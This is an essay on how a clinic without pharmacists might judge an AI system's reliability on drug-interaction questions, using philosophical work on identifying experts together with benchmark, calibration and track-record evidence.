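# Judging an AI system's competence in a field from several indirect indicators

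## What reliable competence is, and why it is judged indirectly

People who consult an AI system about medicine, law or engineering often lack the knowledge to tell whether its answers are right. They can still use its test scores, its record on past cases and the opinion of specialists to decide how far to rely on it. Philosophers have long studied how people without expertise can tell which other people have it, a question known as the novice/expert problem. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

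A clinic faces a modern version of this problem when it decides whether to rely on an AI system for questions about drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the effect or dangers of another. Its doctors know the common interactions, but a patient who takes eight medicines has 28 possible pairs to check, and the clinic employs no pharmacist. It could subscribe to an interaction checker, a database that uses fixed rules to grade each pair from A (no known interaction) to X (avoid the combination). Such checkers are dependable on the pairs they contain. However, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* that the checkers take little account of a patient's circumstances and can miss combinations outside the database. An AI system would accept the whole list in ordinary language, along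 with the patient's age and kidney function.

### Reliability and power

Reliable competence is the ability to answer a large share of a field's questions, with a high rate of right answers, under the conditions of use. Power is the share of the field's questions that a system answers, and reliability is the share of its answers that are right. If a system receives N questions, answers A of them and gets W of those wrong, its power is A/N and its reliability is 1 − W/A. Researchers who work on systems that can decline a question call A/N the coverage and W/A the risk.

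The term "power" comes from Goldman, who used it for the ability to produce a large number of true beliefs. Grundmann, in *Experts*, explains why an account of expertise must include power. A sceptic who suspends judgment on almost everything makes very few mistakes, so she may have an excellent ratio of true to false beliefs about chemistry. But she may still be unable to answer a chemist's questions, and nobody would call her an expert.

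*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that fit the clinic well. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 interaction questions over several years. The narrow model answers 500, 495 of them correctly, and the doctors must deal with the other 9,500 themselves. The broad model answers 8,000 and gets 7,200 right and 800 wrong. If the narrow model's 500 questions are the easiest ones, the doctors already knew most of the answers. The clinic would be right to believe the narrow model whenever it answers, but a model can be this reliable without being competent in the field, and this one is not.

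Even so, the broad model's eight hundred wrong answers about medicines may be more than the clinic can accept. The required rate of right answers depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Goldman admits to "great vagueness" about where the corresponding threshold lies for human experts, and there is no reason to expect a more precise one for machines.

A developer can also trade power against reliability within a single system by estimating its confidence in each answer and withholding answers below a threshold. A higher threshold lowers power and, if the estimates are any good, raises reliability. Zhang and colleagues note that the broad model might reach 99% too if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest, so they compare systems only at the same coverage. Single scores hide this tradeoff. The share of all questions answered correctly treats a refusal as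 an error, while the share answered wrongly treats it as a success, so a system could improve on the second measure by refusing questions at random. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across several fields, uses an index that scores a wrong guess lower than a refusal. That is closer to what the clinic needs, but any such index has to fix in advance how much a refusal is worth, and the clinic may value refusals differently.

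Some models decline a large share of questions. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. Of the questions they answered, Llama got about 56% right and Gemma about 40%.

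The definition includes "under the conditions of use" because a system can be reliable with one form of question and much less so with another. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested three models on 750 interaction cases. GPT-4o-mini was right in 86.6% of cases when it had to pick which of two candidate drugs interacted with a third, but in only 71.3% when it had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. The models are now old, so these figures do not measure current systems. But the clinic's patients arrive with lists of drugs, and the clinic could not judge a system's reliability on those lists from its accuracy on pairs or triples.

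Reliable competence requires less than expertise does. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who answers any question at once. Max can produce true mathematical beliefs on demand, but Grundmann denies that he is an expert because he cannot do the mathematics himself. A system like Max would be enough for the clinic's doctors if it dependably took every answer from an excellent reference work.

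### Why the clinic cannot simply check the answers

The clinic's doctors lack the knowledge to find out whether the system is competent by marking its answers. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot assess its truth, and exoteric if it lies outside the field, where the novice may be able to assess it. Most of what the system would tell the clinic about rare combinations is esoteric to the doctors. They would also have trouble checking the answers against their own opinions because, according to Grundmann, novices hold few opinions about such matters, and agreement with opinions that may be false proves nothing. How convincing an answer sounds is no better a guide, since people often find true theories counterintuitive. Asking the system whether it is competent will not help either, because a charlatan would give the same reply as an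 expert.

The clinic could ask experts to check the system, but experts are scarce and the work is slow. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, a multidisciplinary panel had to annotate 40 complex cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors, to create a standard for scoring the models and the pharmacists. Blotske and colleagues had three board-certified pharmacists independently review each of 750 cases, which required 2,250 judgments before any discussion of disagreements. Their results appeared in December 2025 and covered GPT-4o-mini, but Ceylan and colleagues had already tested GPT-5 that September. Expert checks of this quality tend to cover systems that users are already replacing.

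Some questions have no settled answer, even when experts are available. Blotske and colleagues caution that reference works can differ slightly over whether a drug interaction exists and how severe it is. Older collections also contain plain errors. Blotske and colleagues report that one widely used dataset lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin.

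Ceylan and colleagues ran into the problem on a larger scale when they gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in a Turkish hospital and compared its warnings with those of a commercial checker, UpToDate. GPT-5 produced 726 alerts, and UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them. Among the 84 patients for whom UpToDate listed a serious interaction, the two gave the same grade of severity for 55. That is only a little better than chance, with a Cohen's κ of 0.19 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the 349 alerts are probably false alarms, but Ceylan and colleagues do not treat UpToDate as a gold standard, and their comparison cannot show how many of those alerts concern real interactions that the database lacks.

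Marking can count right answers as mistakes. This problem grows as a system comes to outperform whoever or whatever marks it, because the marker scores every disagreement against the system, including those in which the system is right. Something similar happens with people of unusual ability. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, as Grundmann describes him, grasped the correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs, so a colleague who wanted to verify a result first had to find the proof.

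### Five indicators

When direct checking fails, the clinic has to rely on indicators, which are observable features that make competence more likely but don't guarantee it. Five of them come up often.

- A benchmark score is a system's result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The clinic might learn that the system answered 95% of the questions correctly on a published test of drug interactions.
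- Consistency means giving the same or compatible answers when someone repeats a question, rewords it or links it to another. If the system calls a pair of drugs safe on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, at least one of the answers is wrong.
- Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual rate of being right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should turn out correct.
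- A track record consists of a system's successes and failures on real cases whose outcomes became known. A doctor who could not have judged a warning when it came may be able to see, some weeks later, whether the patient bled.
- Endorsement by experts is the favourable opinion of people who know the field, for instance hospital pharmacists or a professional society. The clinic borrows their judgment without being able to repeat it.

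Track record and endorsement are also among the kinds of evidence Goldman lists for choosing between human experts. The other three indicators suit AI systems particularly well, because nobody can ask a human consultant the same question a hundred times and expect a fresh answer each time.

### Evidence that later evidence can defeat

None of the five indicators gives certainty. Eder and Brössel observe in *Experts* that the literature on human expertise generally assumes no criteria identify experts with certainty, and Grundmann calls the indicators "fallible and defeasible". Evidence is defeasible if it supports a conclusion but can be outweighed or undermined by further evidence. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this happens. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the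 conclusion, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

Suppose the clinic has begun to trust its system because it scored 95% on the published test. A visiting hospital pharmacist then finds 12 mistakes in 60 answers that the system gave to the clinic's own doctors. This error rate of one in five rebuts the conclusion that the system is reliable there, because it is evidence that the system is unreliable. Now suppose instead that the pharmacist never came, but the clinic learns that the test's questions and answers were on the open web when the developer collected its training data. (Blotske and colleagues, for example, posted their datasets on GitHub, where the developers of later models could have picked them up.) The system may have reproduced memorised answers. This possibility undercuts the score as evidence, but it gives the clinic no reason to think that the system is bad.

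The two discoveries call for different responses. After the pharmacist's visit, the clinic has grounds to stop using the system, or at least to find out which questions it gets wrong. After the news about the training data, the clinic is back where it was before it saw the score, and testing the system on new, unpublished questions would provide the missing evidence. Goldman describes a case like this second one. A man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions could still be true, but he no longer has any reason to think so. A defeater can itself be defeated. For example, if the pharmacist had relied on an outdated reference work, some of the 12 mistakes she found might be her own.

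People disagree about how much the clinic may conclude from indicators that survive such challenges. Some hold that several indicators can jointly justify relying on a system, even if none is sufficient alone. Others hold that an expert must understand its field, so a machine without understanding is not an expert, however often it is right. Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that when experts conflict, outsiders who try to apply the criteria will not reliably move from doubt to a better justified judgment. A fourth view sets aside every proxy and counts only performance measured on the system's real work, in the place where people intend to use it.

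## The view that expertise is known by its symptoms

The clinic could ask a hospital pharmacist to vouch for the AI system, but it would first have to decide whether the pharmacist is an expert. No single fact about her settles that. Her degree may be out of date, the colleagues who praise her may be her friends, and charlatans also give fluent answers. The philosopher Oliver Scholz thinks we can still recognise expertise by its symptoms, which are features that are typical of experts but neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. He took the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had used it to describe art.

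### Goodman's symptoms of the aesthetic

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Goodman asked when a symbol, such as a picture or a passage of music, functions as art, instead of defining art. He named four features that tend to occur when a symbol functions this way.

- Syntactic density means that the smallest difference between two marks can make them different symbols. This holds for paintings but not for printed letters.
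- Semantic density means that the things the symbols stand for can also differ by the smallest degree.
- Syntactic repleteness means that many properties of the mark matter. The trace of a heartbeat and the outline of a mountain in a drawing could have the same shape, but the thickness of the line matters only in the drawing.
- Exemplification means that the symbol refers to properties it has itself, as a tailor's swatch shows the colour and weave of a cloth.

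Plenty of art lacks one of these features, and plenty of things that are not art have one. Goodman's tentative suggestion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics*, was that they are "conjunctively sufficient and disjunctively necessary". If S₁ to S₄ are the four symptoms and A means that an experience is aesthetic, this amounts to two claims:

S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄ → A

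A → S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ S₃ ∨ S₄

An experience with all four symptoms is aesthetic, and an experience with none of them is not. Both claims can be true even though no symptom is necessary or sufficient by itself. But four symptoms that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and the two claims classify only two of them. Most disputed cases will be among the other 14.

The claim of sufficiency was also fragile. In 1978 Goodman added a fifth symptom, multiple and complex reference. An experience with only the original four had counted as aesthetic, but its status was undecided under the new list.

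He later weakened the idea further and treated the symptoms as clues, which do not guarantee that something is art and which a work of art can lack. Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, quotes Goodman's 1984 definition of a symptom as a feature that "may, in conjunction with others, make more probable the presence of" a disease or another notable state. A fever alone hardly points to measles, since dozens of illnesses cause one, but a fever with a rash and a cough during an outbreak does. Scholz applies this weaker version to experts, so even someone who shows every symptom is not certain to be an expert.

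### Why Scholz gives up on a definition

Oliver Scholz (2018), in *Symptoms of Expertise*, proposes building an explication of expertise from its symptoms instead of looking for a "classical analysis or reductive definition." Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one.

The best argument for this change of method is that the definitions have a poor record. The psychologist James Shanteau complained that there were almost as many definitions of "expert" as researchers who study experts. Goldman's 2001 definition requires experts to have more true beliefs about their field than most people, or fewer false ones, or both. Scholz criticised it in a 2009 paper, and the philosopher David Coady raised similar objections. *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, by Croce, illustrates the problem with a herbalist who, like the sceptic about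 chemistry, avoids mistakes by suspending judgment, in her case about conventional medical experiments. The oncologists testing a new cancer drug probably have several false beliefs about it, because people who do research risk being wrong, but anyone who wanted to know about the drug would still ask them. Scholz even considered the possibility that a layperson could have more true beliefs and fewer false ones than an expert.

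Another difficulty is that an eighth-century physician could plausibly count as a medical expert, although most of his medical beliefs were false. Goldman himself later used this example, and Scholz remarks that he did so without mentioning their earlier discussion.

The physician would count as an expert if being better than most people were enough, since he knew more than his neighbours. But Eder and Brössel point out that an educated adult easily meets this standard in a population with many children, and that it would allow 49% of the population to be experts in many fields. They also report Jamie Watson's objection that if all the laypeople in a field died, the remaining experts would no longer be better than most, yet they would hardly stop being experts. An absolute threshold avoids this problem, but one set by modern physics might exclude Newton. If experts were instead defined by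 their reputation, a successful charlatan would be a real expert.

A list of symptoms can accommodate all these cases. The eighth-century physician lacks the large stock of true beliefs typical of experts, but like Newton, he has other typical features, such as long training and more skill than his contemporaries. We therefore don't need to find a single property that both men share with a modern oncologist and that the herbalist lacks.

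Quast replies that this gives up too early. He accepts that no single kind of knowledge defines expertise, but he thinks a symptoms approach should at most be the result of a thorough search for a definition. He defines an expert as an authority who is competent enough to perform difficult services reliably and accurately, and who has particular responsibility for them. Croce defines experts as people able to contribute to the progress of their discipline. Eder and Brössel doubt definitions of this kind, because most doctors, engineers and architects use science without adding to it. A pharmacist who has never published anything could still be the person a clinic needs. Quast's definition would count her as an expert, but it doesn't specify how much competence is enough, so it is vague in the same way as Goldman's threshold.

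The dispute over how to define expertise remains unsettled, and Quast is right that past failures don't prove that every future attempt will fail. But Scholz's method has an advantage for someone who has to choose an adviser this month, because it doesn't require a definition.

### Understanding as a symptom

Scholz's other main proposal is that understanding is an important symptom of expertise. He opens his paper with Heraclitus's remark that knowing a lot does not by itself teach a person understanding. Scholz uses "understanding" to mean, roughly, grasping how things are connected. Some philosophers limit understanding to grasping relations of dependence, such as an effect's dependence on its cause. Scholz agrees that these relations are vitally important but does not want a general theory of understanding to be limited to them.

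The difference between knowledge and understanding is easy to see in the clinic's field. One person has memorised a list of a thousand pairs of drugs that interact. Another knows that many of those pairs interact because one drug blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down the other. If a new drug blocks the same enzyme, the second person can work out which older medicines it is likely to affect, while the first has to wait for an updated list.

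Understanding also explains why Max, who gets all his mathematics from a brilliant friend, is not an expert. People can gain knowledge by being told something, but many philosophers hold that they can't gain understanding that way. Max can repeat a theorem correctly without seeing how it follows from other mathematics.

Grundmann denies that an expert needs understanding and offers Ramanujan, whose results came without proofs, as a counterexample. Eder and Brössel are not convinced, because they think the insights described by G. H. Hardy, Ramanujan's host at Cambridge, are a model case of the grasping that understanding requires. The disagreement matters less on Scholz's approach, because a symptom of expertise need not be present in every expert. Ramanujan could have been an expert without understanding, even if understanding is typical of mathematicians.

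This flexibility makes the view hard to refute. A single counterexample can disprove a definition, but removing a feature from a list of symptoms requires showing that experts have it no more often than other people do. That would take a survey of experts, and whoever ran it would need some other way to identify them.

### What the concept contains and what an outsider can see

A feature can be part of expertise without helping an outsider identify experts. Scholz says he is interested in symptoms only as a way to clarify what a concept contains. The word "symptom" can mislead here, because patients or doctors normally notice medical symptoms, while the clinic's doctors cannot observe whether a pharmacist understands her subject. They could ask her to explain a drug interaction, but they would have to understand the explanation to judge it.

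Something can also be evidence of expertise without being part of it, as a licence to practise is. Eder and Brössel give the example of computer science in 1953, when the first degree course had only just been founded. The field already had experts, but none of them had a degree in it. Scholz could therefore be right about what expertise consists of, and the clinic could still have no evidence by which to judge it.

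Goldman addresses the clinic's problem more directly. He imagines a novice who must choose between two putative experts who disagree, and he lists five sources of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that the two present for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of additional putative experts with one side or the other
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who assess the experts' expertise, which includes the appraisals behind formal credentials
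- evidence of the experts' interests and biases on the question
- the experts' track records.

Each source of evidence has weaknesses, and Eder and Brössel discuss most of them. Arguments are excellent evidence for another expert, who can tell whether the premises are plausible and the reasoning is valid. Laypeople often can't, and if they judge by how well someone explains things, they may rate a gifted speaker with little knowledge above an expert who explains badly.

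Agreement is evidence only if the people who agree formed their opinions somewhat independently. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Ten thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is an expert. The outsider also has to know whose agreement matters before counting anyone, so this source of evidence presupposes part of what it is meant to establish.

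Track records are among the strongest indicators, and outsiders can assess some of them, as when an investor judges a broker's advice by what it earned. Grundmann objects that track records are less useful in some fields, since mathematicians and historians do not make predictions and economists are notoriously bad at them. Eder and Brössel answer that claims about any unknown fact, including one about the past, can count as predictions, and that proofs and newly discovered data also belong in a track record. This is a good reply for experts who judge one another, but it does little to help outsiders, who cannot tell an important proof from a trivial one.

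Eder and Brössel consider credentials the only strong indicator that laypeople can readily apply. Even credentials support only a coarse estimate, and only for someone who trusts the institutions that award them and knows roughly how they work. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave such a ranking in a 2011 paper on how the public can assess scientific testimony. She puts laypeople at the bottom, then people with a bachelor's degree in science or a professional degree in an applied speciality far from the question. She puts leaders of the field, whom their peers have honoured with major prizes or academy membership, at the top. Anderson also asks whether the people who testify are honest and epistemically responsible, and whether the experts agree.

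Her ranking would keep the clinic from preferring a dentist's view of drug interactions to a prize-winning pharmacologist's. It would not help much when two pharmacologists of similar standing disagree, and Levy's objection to the whole enterprise is about such disagreements. In general, the most informative evidence about an expert is also the hardest for an outsider to interpret.

### A checklist with scores

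Lists like Goldman's leave the reader to combine the evidence. An older proposal, which Scholz acknowledges drawing on, scores the evidence numerically. In *A Measure for Crackpots*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Gruenberger (1962) wanted to tell the work of a scientist from that of a crackpot. He drew up 13 items as a metric for the merits of a theory and applied them to a universally recognised scientist, a widely discredited crackpot and the advocates of extrasensory perception, whom he placed in a middle group still open to debate.

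Some of the items concern the work, such as whether others can verify it and whether it rests on controlled experiments. Others concern the person's manner. One is the "Fulton non sequitur", named after the steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton, which is the inference that someone people laugh at now must be right because people laughed at Fulton and he was right. Another is the "dollar complex", the belief that one's discovery is worth a fortune.

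An invented case with simple weights shows how such a score works. Suppose the clinic hears from two people who claim to have a new way of predicting drug interactions. A promoter sells a test of the patient's hair. He keeps the method secret and has run no controlled experiments, but he is charming, explains himself clearly and welcomes criticism. A researcher has published her method and tested it properly, but she writes badly, has no well-known supporters and believes that her rivals are conspiring against her. The seven items that mostly concern the work are worth 10 points each and the six that mostly concern manner are worth 5 each, for a maximum of 100. If an item is a fault, such as paranoia, a person earns the points by not having it.

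| Item | Points available | Promoter | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public verifiability | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Predictability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Controlled experimentation | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Occam's razor (no needless assumptions) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fruitfulness | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Authority | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Communication | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Humility | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Open-mindedness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No Fulton non sequitur | 5 | 5 | 0 |
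| No paranoia | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No dollar complex | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No statistics compulsion | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The researcher wins by 55 to 45. If every item carried the same weight, the promoter would win, because he satisfies seven of the 13 items and she satisfies six. The verdict therefore depends on the weights, so they need to be justified. One could do this by scoring many past theories whose fate is now known and seeing which items separated the good ones from the bad.

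Adding up points also assumes that strength on one item can make up for weakness on another. Under the weights in the table, someone whose work nobody can verify and who has never run a controlled experiment could still score 80. Most scientists would consider those two failures disqualifying. A sum also treats each item as having the same meaning regardless of the others, while Goodman's definition refers to features in conjunction. Clear and confident explanation is a good sign in someone whose results other people have confirmed, but in the promoter, whose method is secret, it may be a reason for more suspicion. The total also counts humility and open-mindedness separately, although they may be two aspects of the same trait.

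A checklist is still useful because it makes the assessor consider all 13 items, including those that count against a likeable candidate, and it shows the weights so that other people can dispute them. Someone who forms an overall impression of the promoter also uses weights, but nobody can inspect them.

### Hoffman's five classes of method

Researchers who study experts face the same problem in practice, since they need to know that their participants are experts. Many rely on a rule of thumb that ten years or 10,000 hours of experience make an expert. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, rejects it. The ten years are an average from studies of groups such as famous musicians, and many people become highly proficient sooner, while others never become highly proficient. Hoffman uses the ranks of the medieval craft guilds and notes that a person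 can remain a journeyman, someone who works competently without supervision, for an entire career.

In place of the single rule he sets out five classes of method:

- in-depth career interviews, which cover education, training and the hours a person has spent on the task itself
- professional achievements, standards and licences
- measures of performance at familiar tasks
- analysis of social interaction, or sociometry, which finds out who goes to whom with which problems
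- cognitive task analysis and knowledge elicitation, in which researchers draw out and map what a person knows and how she reasons.

Hoffman calls his rule the Pentapod Principle and states it in two ways. The abstract requires methods from at least three of the classes, while the body of the article asks for "at least two and ideally three". The methods should come from different classes because their errors have different causes. A mediocre pharmacist can have a long career, and a charlatan can have a fine reputation, but someone who isn't good at the work is less likely to have both and also do well on measured tasks. A second manager's opinion would add less because it repeats the same kind of method.

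Studies of weather forecasters illustrate the rule. Researchers examined career records, mapped the forecasters' knowledge and measured their forecasts with a "skill score", which is the improvement over a forecast based only on the local climate. A forecaster who predicts a dry day every day in a desert is nearly always right but has a skill score of about zero. The forecasters identified as experts had forecast in more varied places and spent more time on actual forecasting. When an experienced forecaster reviewed the knowledge maps statement by statement, about 90% of the statements held up. The experts were also 85% accurate in forecasting summer thunderstorms, which are particularly hard to predict.

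Some of this agreement is circular, because the researchers ranked people partly by their hours of forecasting and knowledge of the subject. The accuracy figures are more persuasive, because accuracy is measured against the weather rather than anyone's opinion of the forecaster.

Hoffman's other main case follows the rule less closely. American electric utilities feared losing the knowledge of staff who were about to retire, and they had no time to build tests for dozens of jobs, so managers named the experts. They looked for people who were the only ones able to do something important, or who could handle rare events such as the repair of a unit that fails once in ten years. A typical recommendation was "I'd go to Ted. He's the turbine guy." Researchers then interviewed the chosen people in depth and found, in hindsight, that they had the qualities seen in experts elsewhere. Hoffman grants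 that being chosen by managers might not definitively make someone an expert, though he has no doubt that these people were highly proficient. The case suggests that one kind of evidence, from a well-placed source, can sometimes be enough to start with. But those managers had worked beside Ted for years, and the clinic doesn't have that kind of history with its pharmacist.

### How many symptoms are enough

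Hoffman comes closest to saying how many indicators are enough, giving two or three classes of method, depending on the sentence. Goodman's early answer for art was all four symptoms, but he withdrew it. In his later definition, which Scholz adopts, symptoms together make something more probable, but he gives no number. Gruenberger uses a score. Goldman lists sources without a formula for combining them, and Anderson ranks credentials but does not say how much a higher credential is worth against, say, a better track record.

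The lack of a number matters most when the symptoms conflict. Suppose two pharmacists offer to check the AI system's answers for the clinic. One has a doctorate and a national prize and knows the theory of drug interactions thoroughly, but she has hardly worked on a ward. The other has only the basic qualification, but she has worked on wards for 20 years, and doctors from several hospitals ring her about difficult patients. Anderson's ranking would put the prize-winner first, while sociometry would favour the ward pharmacist. Hoffman's rule does not settle the matter, because two of his classes support the prize-winner (achievements and knowledge) and two support the ward pharmacist (career history and social interaction).

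It does suggest checking next how each of them performs on medication lists like those of the clinic's patients. Hoffman warns researchers never to assume that a person is expert at what appears to be her main task. The prize-winner may be better than anyone at explaining why two drugs interact, but slow to spot the dangerous pair in a list of eight.

A defender of the view can fairly say that we shouldn't expect a general number. Doctors diagnose illnesses from symptoms without a universal formula, and they give a rash more weight in one patient than in another. But doctors have usually learnt how much weight to give a symptom from cases where other evidence, such as a blood test or an autopsy, confirmed the disease. Forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather. For experts on drug interactions, confirmation would have to come from patients' outcomes or from other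 specialists, and for historians it would come almost entirely from other historians. Hoffman acknowledges this gap in his own proposal, saying that he knows of no cases in which the multi-method approach has failed but that criteria for evaluating its success are still needed. Until someone has looked for failures, the lack of known ones is weak evidence that the approach works, even for the human experts it was designed for.

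## The view that indicators of reliability justify trusting a machine

An AI system doesn't have the career or colleagues that Hoffman's methods rely on, but the clinic can still ask how its developers built and tested it and what happened when other people used it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that such evidence can justify believing an algorithm's output even when nobody can follow how the algorithm produced it. Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls his theory computational reliabilism. He and Nico Formanek introduced it in 2018 for computer simulations, and he has since extended it to machine learning.

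### From reliable processes to reliable algorithms

Computational reliabilism is a version of process reliabilism, Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, so a child can have justified beliefs about what she sees without knowing anything about the eye.

Durán argues that an algorithm can justify a belief in the way eyesight can. A doctor is justified in believing the system's warning about two drugs if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose, so a warning doesn't have to get every detail of the chemistry right.

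He also treats reliability as a tendency to get things right, not just a record of past successes. A system that has answered 20 questions correctly may have been lucky, and a well-made thermometer is reliable before anyone has used it. The clinic needs to know how the system would do across the whole range of medication lists its patients might bring.

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán turns to reliability indicators, the methods, measurements and practices that give people reason to believe an algorithm has one. He compares them with the reasons for trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, the researchers using it know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject their findings.

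### Why Durán gives up on inspecting the algorithm

The main alternative is transparency, justifying an output by showing how the algorithm arrived at it. This is hard for a large system. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter to its result. No human could examine every step of a large computation the way mathematicians can go through a proof. In principle, someone could slow the computation down until a person could follow it, but *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts that Humphreys rejected this idea because computational science depends on speed.

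Some methods reveal part of what happens inside an algorithm. One of them, LIME, builds a simple model of how the algorithm behaves around a single prediction. If the algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Durán's more important objection is that even a complete account of this kind would not justify the output. His example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if someone picked one photo from each group at random, the network would rate the criminal's photo as more criminal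 about 95% of the time. Durán instead takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not seem to come from memorisation.

Somebody could now trace which distances between the eyes and which curves of the mouth produced each verdict. That would explain the verdicts but give no reason to believe that a face shows whether someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no information about either.

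The example shows that tracing an output is not enough to justify it, but tracing can still remove a reason to trust the output. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow exposes the mistake. Similarly, if the clinic learnt that its system's warnings depended on the order in which a doctor typed the drugs, it would have an undercutting defeater for those warnings.

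### The three types of indicator at the clinic

Durán groups his indicators into three types. One is technical performance, which includes accuracy and error rates, how developers collected the data, chose the design and tested the algorithm on unfamiliar cases, and the past successes and failures of the techniques they used. A notorious failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to contain a software fault. The clinic could ask the developer for error rates on lists of eight drugs. It could also enter the same list twice, once with brand names and once with generic names, and see what the system does with a name it does not recognise.

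Computer-based scientific practice, as Durán calls it, concerns how well the algorithm incorporates the knowledge of its field. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help patients, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system linked diseases, genes and drugs in a graph, which showed that baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a twin system that recommends a drug from data analysis alone, without this biology. He thinks researchers should not believe the twin's recommendation until they have connected it to what they know about the disease and run some clinical trials.

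This type of indicator is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody programmed the model with the theory of how liver enzymes break down medicines, although its training text probably described the theory many times. Durán allows two routes to justification: either the algorithm implements accepted scientific models or principles, or the relevant community assesses its outputs afterwards against established knowledge. A language model connected to a well-maintained interaction database would arguably qualify by the first route. One that answers from its training alone would depend almost entirely on the second, so the clinic would need to know whether pharmacists had examined its answers.

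Where those pharmacists work would also matter, because Durán thinks an algorithm can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgments. Disagreement alone does not show who was right. Durán also mentions reports that IBM had exaggerated the system's success. Still, the case gives the clinic a reason to ask whether its own system is reliable for the medicines and doses that local doctors prescribe.

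His third type, the social construction of reliability, covers the debates, replications and further tests through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm. After the announcement about baricitinib, other doctors warned that the drug could weaken defences against viruses such as herpes zoster, which would be especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted this concern and continued to study the drug. The criticism showed for which patients the recommendation was unsafe, which neither the accuracy of the search nor the biology in the graph had revealed. For the clinic, comparable evidence would be an independent evaluation, a public record of the system's errors and signs that the developer corrects them. A professional society's approval would be stronger evidence if its members had tried hard to find faults in the system.

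### Whether Durán says how many are enough

Durán holds that good technical performance and a sound scientific basis are both necessary for reliability but not sufficient, even together. He supports this with the example of a model that predicted risk in pneumonia patients. The model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, which was statistically accurate for the hospital's data. Doctors distrusted it because they expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone, while the data reflected the different care asthmatic patients had received.

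The pneumonia model predicted something other than what the doctors wanted to know, which seems to be a failure of its scientific basis. A later paper by Durán and two colleagues lists predicting the right thing as an indicator of the second, scientific type. On that list, the model already fails the second type, so the example does not show that the first two types are insufficient.

Durán gives no further rule. He says that an indicator's relevance depends on the context and that no indicator is decisive for every algorithm. He also admits that he has no full answer to questions about the indicators' "precedence, order, and weight" or about what to do when they conflict. If the clinic's system had excellent test results but only one pharmacist had examined its answers, then under his theory the clinic should look for more scientific and social evidence, but the theory doesn't specify how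 much would be enough.

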